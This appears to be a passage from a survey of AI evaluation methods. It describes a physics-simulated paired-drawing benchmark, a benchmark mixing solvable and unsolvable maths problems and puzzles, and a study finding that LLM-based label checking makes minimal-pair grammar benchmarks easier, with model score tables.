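### Twin scenes with a physics simulator

Pictures of physical scenes can have labels almost as reliable as those of formulas. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) uses drawings of chain reactions with balls, ramps, seesaws and dominoes. The model must say which people in the drawing will die when one of them pushes the first ball, and a physics simulator determines the correct answer. The benchmark has 427 pairs of drawings. The two drawings in a pair differ slightly in one quantity, such as the width of a counterweight, and this difference reverses the outcome for exactly one person.

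To build a pair, the generator simulates a scene and calculates the tipping point for one mechanism. It places the two versions on either side of that point and reruns the simulation to confirm the result. It discards pairs whose outcome changes when it uses finer time steps or alters the friction slightly. Ferrara also removed 73 of the original 500 pairs because an object killed a person in the simulation without touching the figure in the drawing. Even an exact simulator can give a wrong label if the picture doesn't match what it simulates.

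The table shows results in percent for the drawing alone and for the drawing with a hint that states the deciding calculation and the numbers it needs. "Pair fully right" means the model predicted everyone's fate correctly in both drawings.

| Model | Person whose fate changes | With hint | Pair fully right | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |
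| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 51 | 76 | 1 | 15 |

Some of these models would look more capable if the drawings were scored individually instead of in pairs. Four Claude models predicted everyone's fate correctly in 39–47% of the drawings, compared with 25% for always answering that everyone survives. But most of this advantage came from people whose fate was the same in both drawings of a pair. These models gave identical answers to both drawings in 50–69% of pairs, so they often missed the change that mattered.

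On a smaller set of 124 drawings, replacing the picture with exact coordinates changed the accuracy of three Claude models without hints by at most 6 points, so misreading the picture was probably not the main cause of their errors. A hint that pointed to the deciding step helped two of the three only a little. A hint that wrote out the calculation helped all three much more, but it also supplied speeds and other quantities that a still picture can't show. The benchmark therefore doesn't separate failing to think of the calculation from failing to estimate its inputs.

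### Problems with no solution

Most mathematics tests contain only solvable problems, so they can't show whether a model would detect a contradiction. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines solvable and unsolvable problems. Its puzzles have exact solvers, and some of the edits that make puzzles unsolvable are close to minimal. For instance, one edit blocks a junction that every route through a maze uses.

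For competition mathematics, the researchers had a language model plan a contradiction and rewrite a solvable problem to contain it. A model then checked whether the new problem was unsolvable. If it didn't find the contradiction by itself, it could look at the plan and try again. The researchers also checked the final test problems by hand.

The table shows the percentage of solvable problems that the models answered correctly and the percentage of unsolvable problems that they recognised as unsolvable. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and Hitori is a number puzzle.

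| Problems | Gemini 3: solved | recognised | DeepSeek-V3.2: solved | recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitori | 98.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| Hard mazes | 96.0 | 91.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| AIME | 95.0 | 21.2 | 85.0 | 40.3 |

Gemini 3 solved more AIME problems than DeepSeek-V3.2 but recognised only about half as many unsolvable ones. It did well on unsolvable puzzles, so it doesn't treat every problem as solvable. It may treat competition problems that way, since they normally are solvable, or the contradictions in them may be harder to find. Strictly matched problems with contradictions of varying depth could help separate these explanations.

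Training helped less with mathematics than with puzzles. After Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on both, the model recognised 94.5% of unsolvable Hitori puzzles, up from 6.5%, but only 40.4% of unsolvable AIME problems, up from 14.8%.

### When language models check the labels

Where no exact solver exists, designers may want to have language models check the labels instead of people. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar or usage. Only one sentence in each pair is supposed to be acceptable, and a model gets credit if it assigns that sentence a higher probability.

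They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. In 5.5% of the English pairs, no more than half of the judges preferred the sentence labelled acceptable. For example, only half preferred "James is pleasant to flee from" to "James is apt to flee from".

Three language models chose the better sentence in each English pair and agreed with the majority of human judges 93.7–95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. High agreement means little here, because people supported 94.5% of the labels and a program that approved every label would have done about as well. The models caught only 9–20% of the labels that people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%.

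The models' disagreements with the labels were also biased towards pairs that other language models more often get wrong. Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate each sentence separately and flag a pair if the sentence labelled acceptable didn't get the higher rating. They then tested ten smaller language models on the English and French pairs whose labels people supported. These models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. Removing all the flagged pairs raised their scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

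Some of the flagged pairs may just be difficult, since the models also did 13.7 points worse on pairs that a single human judge objected to. But the gap was larger for the pairs Gemini flagged. Tang and Qu suggest that the checking models and the tested models learned similar preferences from similar text, although their data can't confirm this. If they are right, the checker tends to remove valid items that the tested models get wrong.

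A replication with Dutch sentences found a gap of 13.4 points but a smaller rise in scores, 1.6 points more than random removal produced. The ten models' ranking hardly changed in the English and French experiments, so the problem mainly affected the absolute scores. All ten had at most 9 billion parameters, and the effect on larger models may differ.

Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. In the French data, Gemini flagged 426 pairs, but people had rejected the labels of only 85 of them.
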